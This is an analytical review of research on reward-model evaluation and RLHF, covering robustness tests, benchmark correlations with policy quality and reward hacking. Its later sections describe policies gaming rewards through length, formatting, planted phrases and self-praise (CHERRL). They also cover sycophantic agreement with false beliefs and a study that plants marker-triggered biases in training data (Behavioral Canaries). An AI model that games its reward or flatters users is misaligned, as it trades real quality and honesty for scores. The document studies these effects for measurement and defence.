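Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, compared policies trained with a standard reward model and a more robust one. Their method, REFORM, searches for answers that the reward model scores wrongly. To find good answers with low scores, it takes the five most likely next tokens at each step from a policy trained on people's preferences and favours those that lower the reward. To find bad answers with high scores, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours tokens that raise the reward.

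Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to 5% of the training pairs, kept the new answers that reversed the reward model's ranking, and added them to the data with the correct labels. They then trained a new reward model from scratch. When they instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new examples alone, its accuracy on one dataset fell from 68.8% to 51.5%.

The robustness tests added needless length, capital letters, repetition and misspellings, mostly involving harmful words, to the better answer in each pair. The worse answer was left unedited, so any penalty for the edits applied to only one answer and couldn't cancel out. On average, the REFORM reward model lost less accuracy than the standard one, although it did slightly worse with capital letters. Its accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test had only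 512 pairs, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The resulting policies were about equally good. Pathmanathan and Huang compared them under best-of-16 sampling, PPO and DPO, and used the language model Gemini to rate how harmful the answers were. Harmfulness was similar or slightly lower with REFORM, readability hardly changed, and the effects on diversity were small and mixed. They attribute the slight improvement to the removal of spurious correlations.

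They also explain why the robust reward model didn't lead to strange text, even though it was more likely to score such text highly. If the starting policy rarely generates misspelled or oddly capitalised answers, neither best-of-n sampling nor training under a KL penalty is likely to produce them.

The same reasoning explains why the benefit was so small. The result therefore doesn't show that robustness is useless in general. A test built from the policy's own habits, such as the invented comments that the StackExchange policies added, might produce a different result. Pathmanathan and Huang also stopped PPO early, which would hide any advantage that appears only after longer optimisation.

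### Robustness to unfamiliar prompts and answers

Hong and colleagues use "robustness" differently, to mean that a reward model still ranks answers correctly when the prompts are new, when the answers come from language models it hasn't seen, or both. Their main tests use ArmoRM as the gold model. For one standard reward model, rank correlation with the gold scores fell from 0.705 on new prompts with answers from familiar models to 0.587 when the models were unfamiliar too.

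Hong and colleagues trace the problem to the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens. The output layer multiplies the network's internal state to get the score, so training can widen the gap by making that state larger. They argue that these large and uneven internal states make scores unreliable on unfamiliar text. Their fix adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero, which discourages extreme scores.

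Two policies were trained with RLOO, one using a standard reward model and the other using the penalised version. Each policy's score from its own reward model kept rising. The gold reward also kept rising for the policy trained with the penalised model, but it stalled in the second half of training for the other policy.

That is a real advantage, but the penalised reward model also agreed better with the gold model on every kind of test data, so higher accuracy could explain it. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) trains reward models to ignore shortcuts such as length. This improved results both on unfamiliar preference data and in downstream tests, so higher accuracy could explain the downstream gains here too.

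A second experiment by Hong and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of consistency from that of accuracy, because its two reward models had almost the same overall accuracy on RM-Bench. One was the published Skywork model and the other was their penalised version, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The team used each one to train a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters. RM-Bench pairs are hard when the worse answer has the more elaborate style and easy when the better answer does.

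| Measure | Standard | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 88.4% | 85.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 47.8% | 52.1% |
| Policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 8.41% | 9.02% |
| Policy's average answer length in characters | 2,180 | 1,337 |

The penalised reward model did better when style favoured the wrong answer and worse when it favoured the right one, which suggests that it relied less on style. Overall accuracy did not reflect this change because the gains and losses cancelled out.

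The effect on policy quality was small. Hong and colleagues report a 7% relative increase in win rate, but the absolute gain is only 0.6 percentage points. AlpacaEval 2 has about 800 prompts, so a gap that small could be due to chance. Answers, however, were 39% shorter than with the standard reward model and 40% shorter than the starting policy's, with no loss in the adjusted win rate.

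## Does any robustness measure predict policy quality better than accuracy does?

Several robustness measures have predicted policy quality much better than RewardBench accuracy has. But RewardBench's mathematics pairs are a poor test, and pairwise accuracy on better pairs predicts policy quality about as well as most of the alternatives. The best result for an alternative measure comes from only seven reward models.

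### One right solution against nine wrong ones

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, a person wrote the right solution and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the wrong one. People skip steps that language models spell out, so a reward model can tell the two apart by style. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RewardMATH, a benchmark designed to remove this cue. It replaces the human solution with a machine-written version, which must outscore nine wrong solutions from various language models, so random guessing gets 10%.

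*AceMath* (2024), a report on language models for mathematics, puts the best accuracy on RewardBench's version above 95%, while most reward models get around 30% or less on RewardMATH. Having to score the right solution above nine wrong ones explains only part of the gap. A reward model that got each comparison right 95% of the time, independently, would get all nine right 63% of the time, and more often if its errors clustered on the same problems. The wrong solutions in RewardMATH must also be harder to tell from the right one.

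Kim and colleagues reported that the quality of optimised policies correlated strongly with RewardMATH scores but hardly at all with RewardBench scores. The follow-up by Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, gives enough detail to see why. A small OpenAssistant reward model scored 95.1% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, but only 20.2% when the researchers replaced the human solutions with GPT-4o's and kept the same wrong solutions. Against nine wrong solutions it scored 7.0%, worse than guessing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so the reward model had probably been choosing the shorter text. PPO with this reward model produced the worst of ten policies.

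### Sixteen designs for a mathematics test

The follow-up compared 16 test designs, all built on MATH500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems. Kim and colleagues scored 14 published reward models on each design. They then used the reward models for best-of-64 sampling and, where practical, for PPO. The policies were Llama 3 8B Instruct and MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a model specialized for mathematics.

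The table gives Pearson correlations between five of the designs and the policies' accuracy on MATH500, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Solutions compared | Mistral, PPO (10 reward models) | Llama, PPO (9) | Mistral, best-of-64 (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench pairs | One human and right, one from GPT-4 and wrong | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Matched pairs | One from GPT-4o and right, one from a random model and wrong | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
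| RewardMATH format | One right, nine wrong | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| RM-Bench format | One right and one wrong, each in three styles | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Three against three | Three right and three wrong, from various models | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The second row is ordinary pairwise accuracy, with one right and one wrong solution per problem, as in RewardBench. Changing only who wrote the solutions raised the correlation with the Mistral PPO results from 0.06 to 0.86. A Williams test, which compares two correlations from the same sample, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for this difference. Using three right and three wrong solutions raised the correlation further, to 0.91, but that increase has a p-value of about 0.3 and could easily be chance. These results support better accuracy tests, but they don't show that developers should use something other than accuracy.

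It also helps to take wrong solutions from many models. When they all came from one model, the test's usefulness depended heavily on which model it was. Wrong solutions from different models were nearly five times as varied, by a measure based on text embeddings, as three restyled versions of one solution. The limited variety from restyling may be why the RM-Bench format, the only one of the five that deliberately varies style, predicted policy quality less well than matched pairs did.

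Kim and colleagues chose among designs by how well each tracked a quantity they call the degree of overoptimisation:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the starting policy under best-of-n sampling, up to n = 1,024. The curve $f$ shows the improvement when a trusted scorer picks the answers, and $g$ shows the improvement when the tested reward model picks them. The trusted scorer is either a strong reward model or a check of the final answer. A $\gamma$ of 0 means the reward model does as well as the trusted scorer, and a $\gamma$ of 1 usually means its picks bring no improvement. OpenAssistant's model had a $\gamma$ of 0.994 with the Mistral policy.

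Despite its name, $\gamma$ mostly measures how much improvement a reward model misses. It is high when the reward model's picks never improve, and also when they improve and then get worse. Both $\gamma$ and the best-of-64 result depend on the same reward model's picks from the same policy, so a strong correlation between them isn't surprising. PPO is a better check, and $\gamma$ accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the PPO policies' scores. But measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 model calls per reward model, so Kim and colleagues wanted a test that tracks it but needs less compute.

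The design that tracked $\gamma$ best compared three right solutions with three wrong ones and required every right solution to beat every wrong one. It accounted for 94% of the variation in $\gamma$ and 74% of the variation in PPO results. Averaging over the nine pairs instead accounted for 89% and 83%. Kim and colleagues connect this difference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. With ten policies, the difference is too small to support that. A simpler explanation is that $\gamma$ comes from best-of-n sampling, which the strict design resembles because one overrated wrong answer is enough to cause a failure in both.

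The study has other limits. It tested both the reward models and the policies on MATH500 problems, so being good at those particular problems would raise both scores. After PPO, the Mistral policies' scores ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2%, and the margin of error on 500 problems is about four points.

Kim and colleagues also tried the three-against-three test on code and safety, with nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. The test predicted code results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. In safety, its rank correlation was just above 0.6, while RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with safe behaviour. The safety results come from only 200 prompts, and the linear relationship for the three-against-three test wasn't statistically significant.

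### Accuracy when style favours the wrong answer

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was meant to predict policy quality better by testing reward models for style bias. Its creators used GPT-4o to write most of the right and wrong answers, and made a short, a detailed and a detailed Markdown version of each. Even the best of nearly 40 reward models overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, preferred the right answer only 46.6% of the time when style favoured the wrong one (its "hard accuracy").

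Liu and colleagues tested whether RM-Bench predicts policy quality, using policies that other researchers had trained with PPO and four reward models. Across tests of mathematics, code and safety, the correlation with policy performance was 0.55 for RM-Bench scores (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for RewardBench scores (p = 0.51).

These p-values match a sample of 12, which four reward models and three kinds of task would give. But three results from the same policy aren't independent, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but same-style accuracy for code, because language models usually write code in a consistent Markdown style. Even with that reason, choosing the measure separately for each task makes it easier to find a correlation.

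They also found that reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat questions produced policies that lost less of their score when a benchmark adjusted for style. This result also comes from four reward models. Three had hard accuracies between 12.6% and 20.2%, and the fourth had 52.8%, so the trend depends heavily on the fourth.

High hard accuracy doesn't always mean that a reward model ignores style. One that did would do equally well whether style favoured the right solution, the wrong one or neither. The reward model trained on the Nectar dataset got 63.6% on hard mathematics comparisons, where style favours the wrong solution, while Skywork got 28.4%. But the Nectar model got 47.8% when both solutions had the same style, and 32.1% when style favoured the right one. It was close to guessing about the mathematics and preferred plainer text.

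### Right verdicts for the right reasons

The largest reported advantage over accuracy comes from a test by Lai and colleagues of the reasons that generative reward models give for their verdicts. For each labelled pair, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation of why one answer was better, then checked whether the reward model's explanation identified the same decisive point, such as a calculation error. Their F-Score is the share of pairs on which the reward model gives both the right verdict and matching reasons.

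The F-Score separates the two reward models whose policies had diverged despite nearly equal accuracy. RRM-32B's policy got much worse. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

Lai and colleagues then compared both measures with the trained policies' average performance on eight tests, for seven reward models. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and leave out RRM-32B.

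| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | F-Score, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | F-Score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Much of accuracy's weakness as a predictor comes from RRM-32B. Without it, accuracy predicts policy quality fairly well on all three benchmarks, though the F-Score still does better. Predicting a collapse is valuable, but this one occurred in a single training run.

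Two of the other six reward models were trained with R-Align, the researchers' own method, which rewards a model only when both its verdict and its reasons are right. These two had the highest F-Scores of the six and produced the best policies. This is good evidence for R-Align, but it is harder to judge how well the F-Score predicts policy quality, because the training could have improved the reward models in other ways too.

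With ordinary training, which rewards only the verdict, the F-Score and the resulting policy's average moved in opposite directions. Training lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's F-Score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, while the policy's average rose from 59.1 to 59.4. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's F-Score from 39.5% to 40.4%, while the policy's average fell from 58.1 to 57.6. Differences this small may be noise.

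The F-Score checks the reasons a reward model gives for its verdict, whereas a consistency test edits the answers and checks whether the verdict changes. Both could detect the same flaw. For example, a reward model that prefers an answer for its bullet points gives a bad reason, and it might also change its verdict if the bullet points moved to the other answer. But most of the reward models in these experiments output only a number and give no reasons to check, so a test of them would have to edit the answers.

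### Weighting errors by the harm they do

Another approach, which Shang and colleagues take, keeps accuracy but weights each error by its likely harm. In a simplified policy, the push on an answer is its probability multiplied by its score's lead over the policy's average. Suppose the average is 0.5 and the reward model overrates three bad answers:

| Bad answer | Score | Probability | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
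| Common and overrated | 0.9 | 20% | +0.08 |
| Rare and overrated | 0.9 | 0.1% | +0.0004 |
| Overrated but below average | 0.3 | 20% | −0.04 |

If three bad answers each outrank one better answer, plain accuracy counts three equal errors, but only the first is likely to do much harm early in training.

Shang and colleagues usually saw an improvement over plain accuracy across several datasets and across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, though some correlations stayed weak. Developers would have to recalculate such a score for each new policy because the harm depends on which answers the policy produces, so a single public ranking of reward models couldn't provide it.

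In the Chatbot Arena experiment, accuracy on human votes was a better predictor than the rival measures. However, LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that ROC AUC was the best predictor on questions with checkable answers. ROC AUC is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so it is close to the average over pairs that worked well in three-against-three comparisons.

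Better test pairs don't always solve the problem, as the low correlations for *Personalized RewardBench* showed.

### How much can ten reward models show?

Each PPO result requires a full training run, so most of these correlations come from ten reward models or fewer. The usual confidence interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ reward models first converts $r$ to

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

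which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives the 95% interval. For a correlation of 0.6, ten reward models give an interval from −0.05 to 0.89. With 30 it runs from 0.31 to 0.79, and with 100 from 0.46 to 0.71.

The table applies this to the main comparisons, including two from earlier experiments, one on training speed and one on Chatbot Arena votes.

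| Rival measure | Policy outcome | Reward models | Rival's correlation | Accuracy's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three against three | Mathematics after PPO (Mistral) | 10 | 0.91 (0.66 to 0.98) | RewardBench pairs: 0.06 (−0.59 to 0.66); matched pairs: 0.86 (0.49 to 0.97) |
| F-Score on HelpSteer3 | Average of eight tests after RLHF | 7 | 0.95 (0.68 to 0.99) | 0.37 (−0.53 to 0.88) |
| Accuracy weighted towards weak categories | Human votes after DPO | 9 | 0.80 (0.29 to 0.96) | 0.77 (0.22 to 0.95) |
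| Reward variance | Early gain in gold reward | 6 | 0.83 (0.06 to 0.98) | −0.28 (−0.89 to 0.69) |
| RM-Bench | Mathematics, code and safety after PPO | 4 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

The last row has no intervals because its 12 results aren't independent. Reward Auditor's correlation of −0.881 is left out because that study didn't test accuracy on the same policies. The intervals assume that the reward models were sampled randomly, not chosen as a deliberate mix of very good and very bad ones.

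One measure can be better than another even when their intervals overlap, because both use the same reward models and their errors partly cancel. The Williams test accounts for this, and it found a difference between RewardBench pairs and matched pairs. But if two measures rank the reward models almost identically, no analysis can show which one predicts policy quality better.

In the largest set of PPO runs, by Malik and colleagues, scores on RM-Bench and RewardBench had a correlation of 0.98 across 17 reward models. Three of those models were trained with reversed labels and should do badly on any test, which probably explains much of the correlation. Malik and colleagues also found that other benchmarks predicted PPO results as poorly as RewardBench 2 did.

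A correlation of 0.98 between the two tests means that neither can predict policy quality much better than the other. If each test's scores are standardised and scaled to form a vector of length 1, the two vectors are $\sqrt{2 - 2(0.98)} = 0.2$ apart. Their correlations with any measure of policy quality can therefore differ by at most 0.2 in that sample. Separating their effects in a regression would take about 25 times as many reward models as if the tests were uncorrelated.

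The tests in Kim and colleagues' study overlap less. Across their 14 reward models, the correlations between tests are:

| | Matched pairs | RewardMATH format | RM-Bench format | Three against three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench pairs | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Matched pairs | | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| RewardMATH format | | | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| RM-Bench format | | | | 0.68 |

The three tests that predicted policies best are nearly interchangeable. The RM-Bench format is different enough to ask whether it adds anything to matched-pair accuracy. A partial correlation answers this by removing what accuracy already predicts:

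$$r_{qs \cdot a} = \frac{r_{qs} - r_{qa}\,r_{sa}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{qa}^2)(1-r_{sa}^2)}}$$

Here $q$ is policy quality, $s$ is the score in the RM-Bench format and $a$ is matched-pair accuracy. For the ten Mistral policies trained with PPO, $r_{qs}$ is 0.64, $r_{qa}$ is 0.86 and $r_{sa}$ is 0.68, so the partial correlation between $q$ and $s$ controlling for $a$ is only about 0.15. The partial correlation between $q$ and $a$ controlling for $s$ is about 0.75. The interval around 0.15 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the RM-Bench score might still add something useful to accuracy, though there is no sign of that in this sample.

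### What would a fair test control for?

A fair test would use accuracy on pairs that resemble the policy's own answers as its baseline, because almost any measure looks like a good predictor compared with accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. It would then measure how much adding a consistency score improves the prediction of policy quality. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 30 reward models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 86.

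The reward models should also share a base model and be about the same size. Otherwise a robust reward model may produce a better policy because it is larger, or a worse one because its base model doesn't match the policy's, as happened with the Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment. Reward variance needs to be similar too, or some policies will learn faster than others. Researchers should compare policies at the same KL divergence as well as at their best checkpoints, since stopping early can hide overoptimisation.

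Each reward model needs several training runs, because one collapsed run can change a correlation across seven models as much as RRM-32B did. The policies' test prompts should differ from those used to score the reward models, and whoever judges the policies shouldn't share the style preferences under study. Choosing the consistency measure before seeing any policy results would also help.

Two existing reward models, BTRM_Qwen2_7b and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, have almost the same overall accuracy on RM-Bench (64.9% and 64.8%), but style affects them differently. BTRM_Qwen2_7b's accuracy falls from 90.7% when style favours the right answer to 34.5% when it favours the wrong one, while SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct's rises from 57.5% to 69.4%. The models also differ in size and training method, so comparing one policy from each wouldn't isolate the effect of style. Training many such pairs from the same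 base model would isolate it.

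## When a reward model over-weights a feature, does the policy learn to produce it?

A policy usually learns to produce a feature that its reward model over-weights, but the strength of the reward model's preference is a poor guide to how much the policy changes. In one study, researchers added a bonus for a useless feature in eight settings, and the policy learned to exploit it in six. In another, the reward model clearly preferred a planted string of letters, but the policy became only 8% to 13% more likely to produce it. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this kind of reward hacking "feature-level exploitation" and describe it as the most common. They argue that policies do this because producing a surface feature is easier than reasoning better.

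### Longer answers

Length is the best-known case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train policies built on Llama-7B with three sets of preferences: WebGPT (questions with human judgments), StackExchange (technical questions with user votes) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-made preferences). All three reward models tended to score longer answers higher, with an average correlation between length and score of 0.55 to 0.72 among eight answers to the same prompt. After PPO, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on StackExchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

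Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting answers into 20-token bands and comparing scores before and after training within each band. Gains within bands accounted for 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on StackExchange. The WebGPT and StackExchange figures are shaky because few of the trained policy's answers were as short as the original ones. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept answer lengths closer to those of the original answers, the WebGPT figure was 15%.

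They also replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models preferred the resulting answers to the starting policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the policy trained with the length formula scored one percentage point higher than the one trained with the reward model.

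The annotators' preference for long answers can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave longer text than training with the formula did, but won only 48% of comparisons. Some of the length added by training may therefore have been useful.

Singhal and colleagues then tried three ways of weakening the link between length and score. They balanced the training pairs so that longer answers had no advantage, added pairs in which the losing answer came from a different prompt, or kept only pairs on which an earlier reward model was unsure. Each cell below gives the correlation between length and score, then the change in the policy's average length.

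| Reward model | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.72, +130% | 0.55, +27% | 0.67, +59% |
| Balanced pairs | −0.13, no result | −0.09, −27% | 0.62, +39% |
| Added mismatched pairs | 0.35, +39% | 0.37, +26% | 0.43, +90% |
| Unsure pairs only | 0.67, +41% | 0.31, +20% | 0.57, +64% |

In all 11 cases with a result, the sign of the correlation matched the direction of the change. The size of the correlation was much less informative. On RLCD, the reward model with the weakest correlation led to the longest answers. This may partly be because early training is driven by the covariance, which, unlike the correlation, depends on how widely lengths and scores vary.

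### Bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took 200 answers with each formatting feature, removed the feature, and checked which version a reward model scored higher. FsfairX, an openly available reward model, scored the version with bold text higher in 95.5% of pairs and the version with a list higher in 68.5%, but the version with emojis higher in only 15%. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, chose the version with emojis in 87% of pairs.

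They also created format preferences deliberately. First they removed every training pair containing bold text or lists and trained a baseline reward model on the rest. It preferred lists 51% of the time and bold text 57.5% of the time. Then they added pairs in which the two answers differed only in that the winner had a list. The preference for lists rose to 77.5% when these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, and to 71.5% when they made up only 0.14%. Adding 0.7% bold pairs instead raised the preference for bold text to 88%.

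Zhang and colleagues used four reward models to train copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO. One was the baseline, and the other three had a planted preference for lists, for bold text, or for both. For each prompt, the policy generated five answers and was trained on the best and worst. After training, all four policies used more bold text and more lists than the original Llama.

The baseline result is surprising, because that reward model's scores hardly depended on whether an answer kept its list. Perhaps Llama's better answers also tended to have lists, so training on them made lists more common. The slight preference for bold text could also have increased lists if the two often appeared together. Either way, some of the growth in lists would have happened without a planted preference, so the effect of planting one is only the difference from the baseline policy.

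### Eight settings with a known bonus

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment for training in which a language model serves as the reward model by scoring answers against a written list of criteria. The reward includes a planted bonus, which CHERRL tracks separately from the rest.

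CHERRL uses two judges. One scores how well an answer meets the criteria, from 0 to 1. The other looks for a single useless feature and returns $b = 1$ if it finds the feature and $b = 0$ otherwise. The policy's reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

An answer with a clean score of 0.6 therefore earns 1.1 if it has the feature. The researchers train the policy only on this total, the proxy reward, and record the clean score as the gold reward.

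The researchers tested bonuses for four features on VerInstruct, a set of tasks with detailed instructions, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO. The lexical bonus rewarded particular wording, such as "empower" in one task set and "feel free" in the other. The tone bonus rewarded blessings and warm closing phrases, the self-praise bonus rewarded statements that the answer was good, and the format bonus rewarded a particular structure, such as a division into three parts.

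| Bonus | Hacking began on VerInstruct | Hacking began on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Tone | No hacking | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Format | Step 301 | No hacking |

In the six settings with hacking, the total reward kept climbing after this point while the clean score levelled off or fell. The researchers dated the start of hacking using the gap between the total and clean scores and the feature's presence in many of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common date. The smallest gap threshold, 0.08, corresponds to 16% of answers earning the bonus. Most of the dates barely changed with the thresholds, but the format bonus on VerInstruct spread so gradually that its start ranged from step 301 to step 443.

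Separate tests showed how much the bonuses cost:

| Training | IFBench, after VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Lexical | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Tone | Not tested | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Format | 27.3 | Not tested |

On IFBench, a test of instruction following, all three policies trained with a bonus did worse than the untrained model. On HealthBench, the lexical and tone bonuses reduced the benefit of training but did not eliminate it. These tests are a useful check on the clean judge, which could have its own biases. Two of the researchers also graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095.

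Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the two remaining bonuses had no effect because the features were too rare. Few answers to VerInstruct's tasks end with a blessing, and few medical answers follow a rigid structure. The covariance rule supports this explanation, because the bonus contributes $0.5\,p(1-p)$ to the covariance, where $p$ is the share of answers with the feature. This contribution is 0.045 when one answer in ten has the feature and 0.0005 when one in a thousand does.

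The researchers present this as a hypothesis and expect that much longer training would let the policy find both features. Ability wasn't the obstacle for tone, since Qwen wrote in the rewarded tone 98.7% of the time when asked to. It produced the rewarded format only 66% of the time when asked, so difficulty may have contributed there. Training the starting policy on a few answers that end with a blessing, then repeating the experiment, would test the role of rarity more directly.

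Rarity may also affect when hacking begins, but the researchers emphasise a different factor. Over the first 60 steps, they compared the odds that a good answer had the feature with the odds that a worse answer did. For self-praise, the ratio of the two was 0.53 on VerInstruct and 0.57 on HealthBench, so good answers contained it less often. Those were the two settings where hacking began last. For the features that policies exploited earliest, the ratio was close to 1. This is what the covariance would predict:

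$$\text{Cov}(b, J_{\text{biased}}) = \text{Cov}(b, J_{\text{clean}}) + 0.5\,p(1-p)$$

If self-praise appears mostly in poor answers, the first term is negative and cancels part of the bonus. Suppose 5% of answers contain self-praise and their clean scores average 0.3 lower than the rest. The bonus contributes 0.024 and the lower scores subtract 0.014, leaving about 40% of the bonus's effect. The order within each task fits this account, but each task has only three features, and the ones that started early may have been more common.

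A larger bonus made hacking start earlier, though by less than one might expect. Raising the lexical bonus on HealthBench from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start from step 133 to step 70. The same change to the format bonus on VerInstruct moved it from step 316 to step 262. Once the format appeared in 20% of answers, it took about 140 more steps to reach 30%, regardless of the bonus size. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute this to the format being hard to write in. GRPO may also have limited the effect of a larger bonus, because it usually divides rewards by their standard deviation. Once the bonus causes most of the variation in rewards, increasing it further makes little difference.

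### How much of a bias reaches the policy

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) measured the same bias in the reward model and in the policy. They wanted to detect whether a company had trained on its customers' private documents. They placed a marker in some documents and simulated feedback that, when the marker was present, favoured answers containing a distinctive pattern, such as an odd string of capital letters. A policy trained on those documents should become more likely to produce the pattern when the marker is present.

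They altered 1% of the training examples in this way, trained a reward model, and then used PPO or GRPO to train small policies on question answering (RepliQA) and meeting summarisation (QMSum). The reward model's bias is how much higher, on average, it scores an answer containing the string when the document is marked than when it is unmarked. The policy's shift is the corresponding difference in the string's log probability.

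| | RepliQA | QMSum |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in the reward model | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Shift in the policy | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Shift divided by bias | 17% | 23% |

A shift of 0.08 makes the string 8% more likely, and a shift of 0.12 makes it 13% more likely. If the policy would otherwise write the string in one answer in a thousand, a reader wouldn't notice either change. Quality scores didn't change.

The effect also varied between training runs. For each task, the researchers trained 50 policies with the marked documents and 50 without access to documents. When they set the test to flag at most 10% of the policies without access, it flagged 67% of the policies trained with marked documents on RepliQA and 60% on QMSum. In the remaining runs, the shift was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

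Chen and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a "lossy" channel that passes on about 17% to 23% of the reward model's bias, which they say is consistent with the KL penalty. But the percentage is hard to interpret, because the bias is measured in points of reward and the policy's shift in units of log-probability. Doubling both every score and $\beta$ would leave the best policy unchanged but halve the percentage.

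A more meaningful comparison uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which an extra reward of $\Delta$ raises an answer's log-odds by $\Delta/\beta$. If the extra reward is 0.48 and $\beta$ is 1, the log-odds would rise by 0.48, which would count as 100% transmission for a rare string. If $\beta$ is 5, they would rise by about 0.1, or 20%.

The experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.01 for PPO and 0.04 for GRPO. By the same formula, the log-odds would rise by about 48 and 12, respectively, enough to make the string almost certain unless it was extremely rare to begin with. This estimate is rough because the measured bias compares one answer in two contexts, not two answers in the same context. Still, the KL penalty probably doesn't explain such small shifts. More likely, training ended far from the optimum, since it made only one pass through the data, few examples had the marker,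 and the policy could learn from the bonus only when it happened to write the string.

Chen and colleagues didn't vary the penalty on its own. GRPO had four times PPO's penalty and a slightly larger average shift, but the difference in shift was not statistically significant. Because the two algorithms also differ in many other ways, this comparison is weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

Singhal and colleagues raised the penalty $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.12 in their experiments on length. According to the first-order rule, tripling $\beta$ should cut the growth in length to a third.

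| Dataset | Added tokens, β = 0.04 | Predicted, β = 0.12 | Actual, β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 130 | 43 | 20 |
| StackExchange | 54 | 18 | 47 |
| RLCD | 35 | 12 | 38 |

The stronger penalty removed most of the growth on WebGPT but had little effect on the other two datasets. Some of these changes were too large for the rule to be accurate. StackExchange answers were also close to the maximum length, which probably limited their growth under the weaker penalty. Even so, these results give developers little reason to assume that a stronger penalty will limit the growth of a particular feature.

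### Agreement with false beliefs

Reward models can also favour harmful behaviour that nobody planted. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. By the covariance rule, weak optimisation makes a policy more sycophantic on a prompt if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct the mistake.

They trace this gap in scores to the people who label the training data. If the reward model learns the labelers' preferences perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds that a labeler prefers an agreeing answer to a correcting one. The gap can therefore be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers beat a correction 65% of the time, and the other 20%, which are blatantly wrong, win only 5% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 53% of comparisons, but their average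 score is 0.09 lower than that of corrections, because the heavy losses outweigh the narrow wins.

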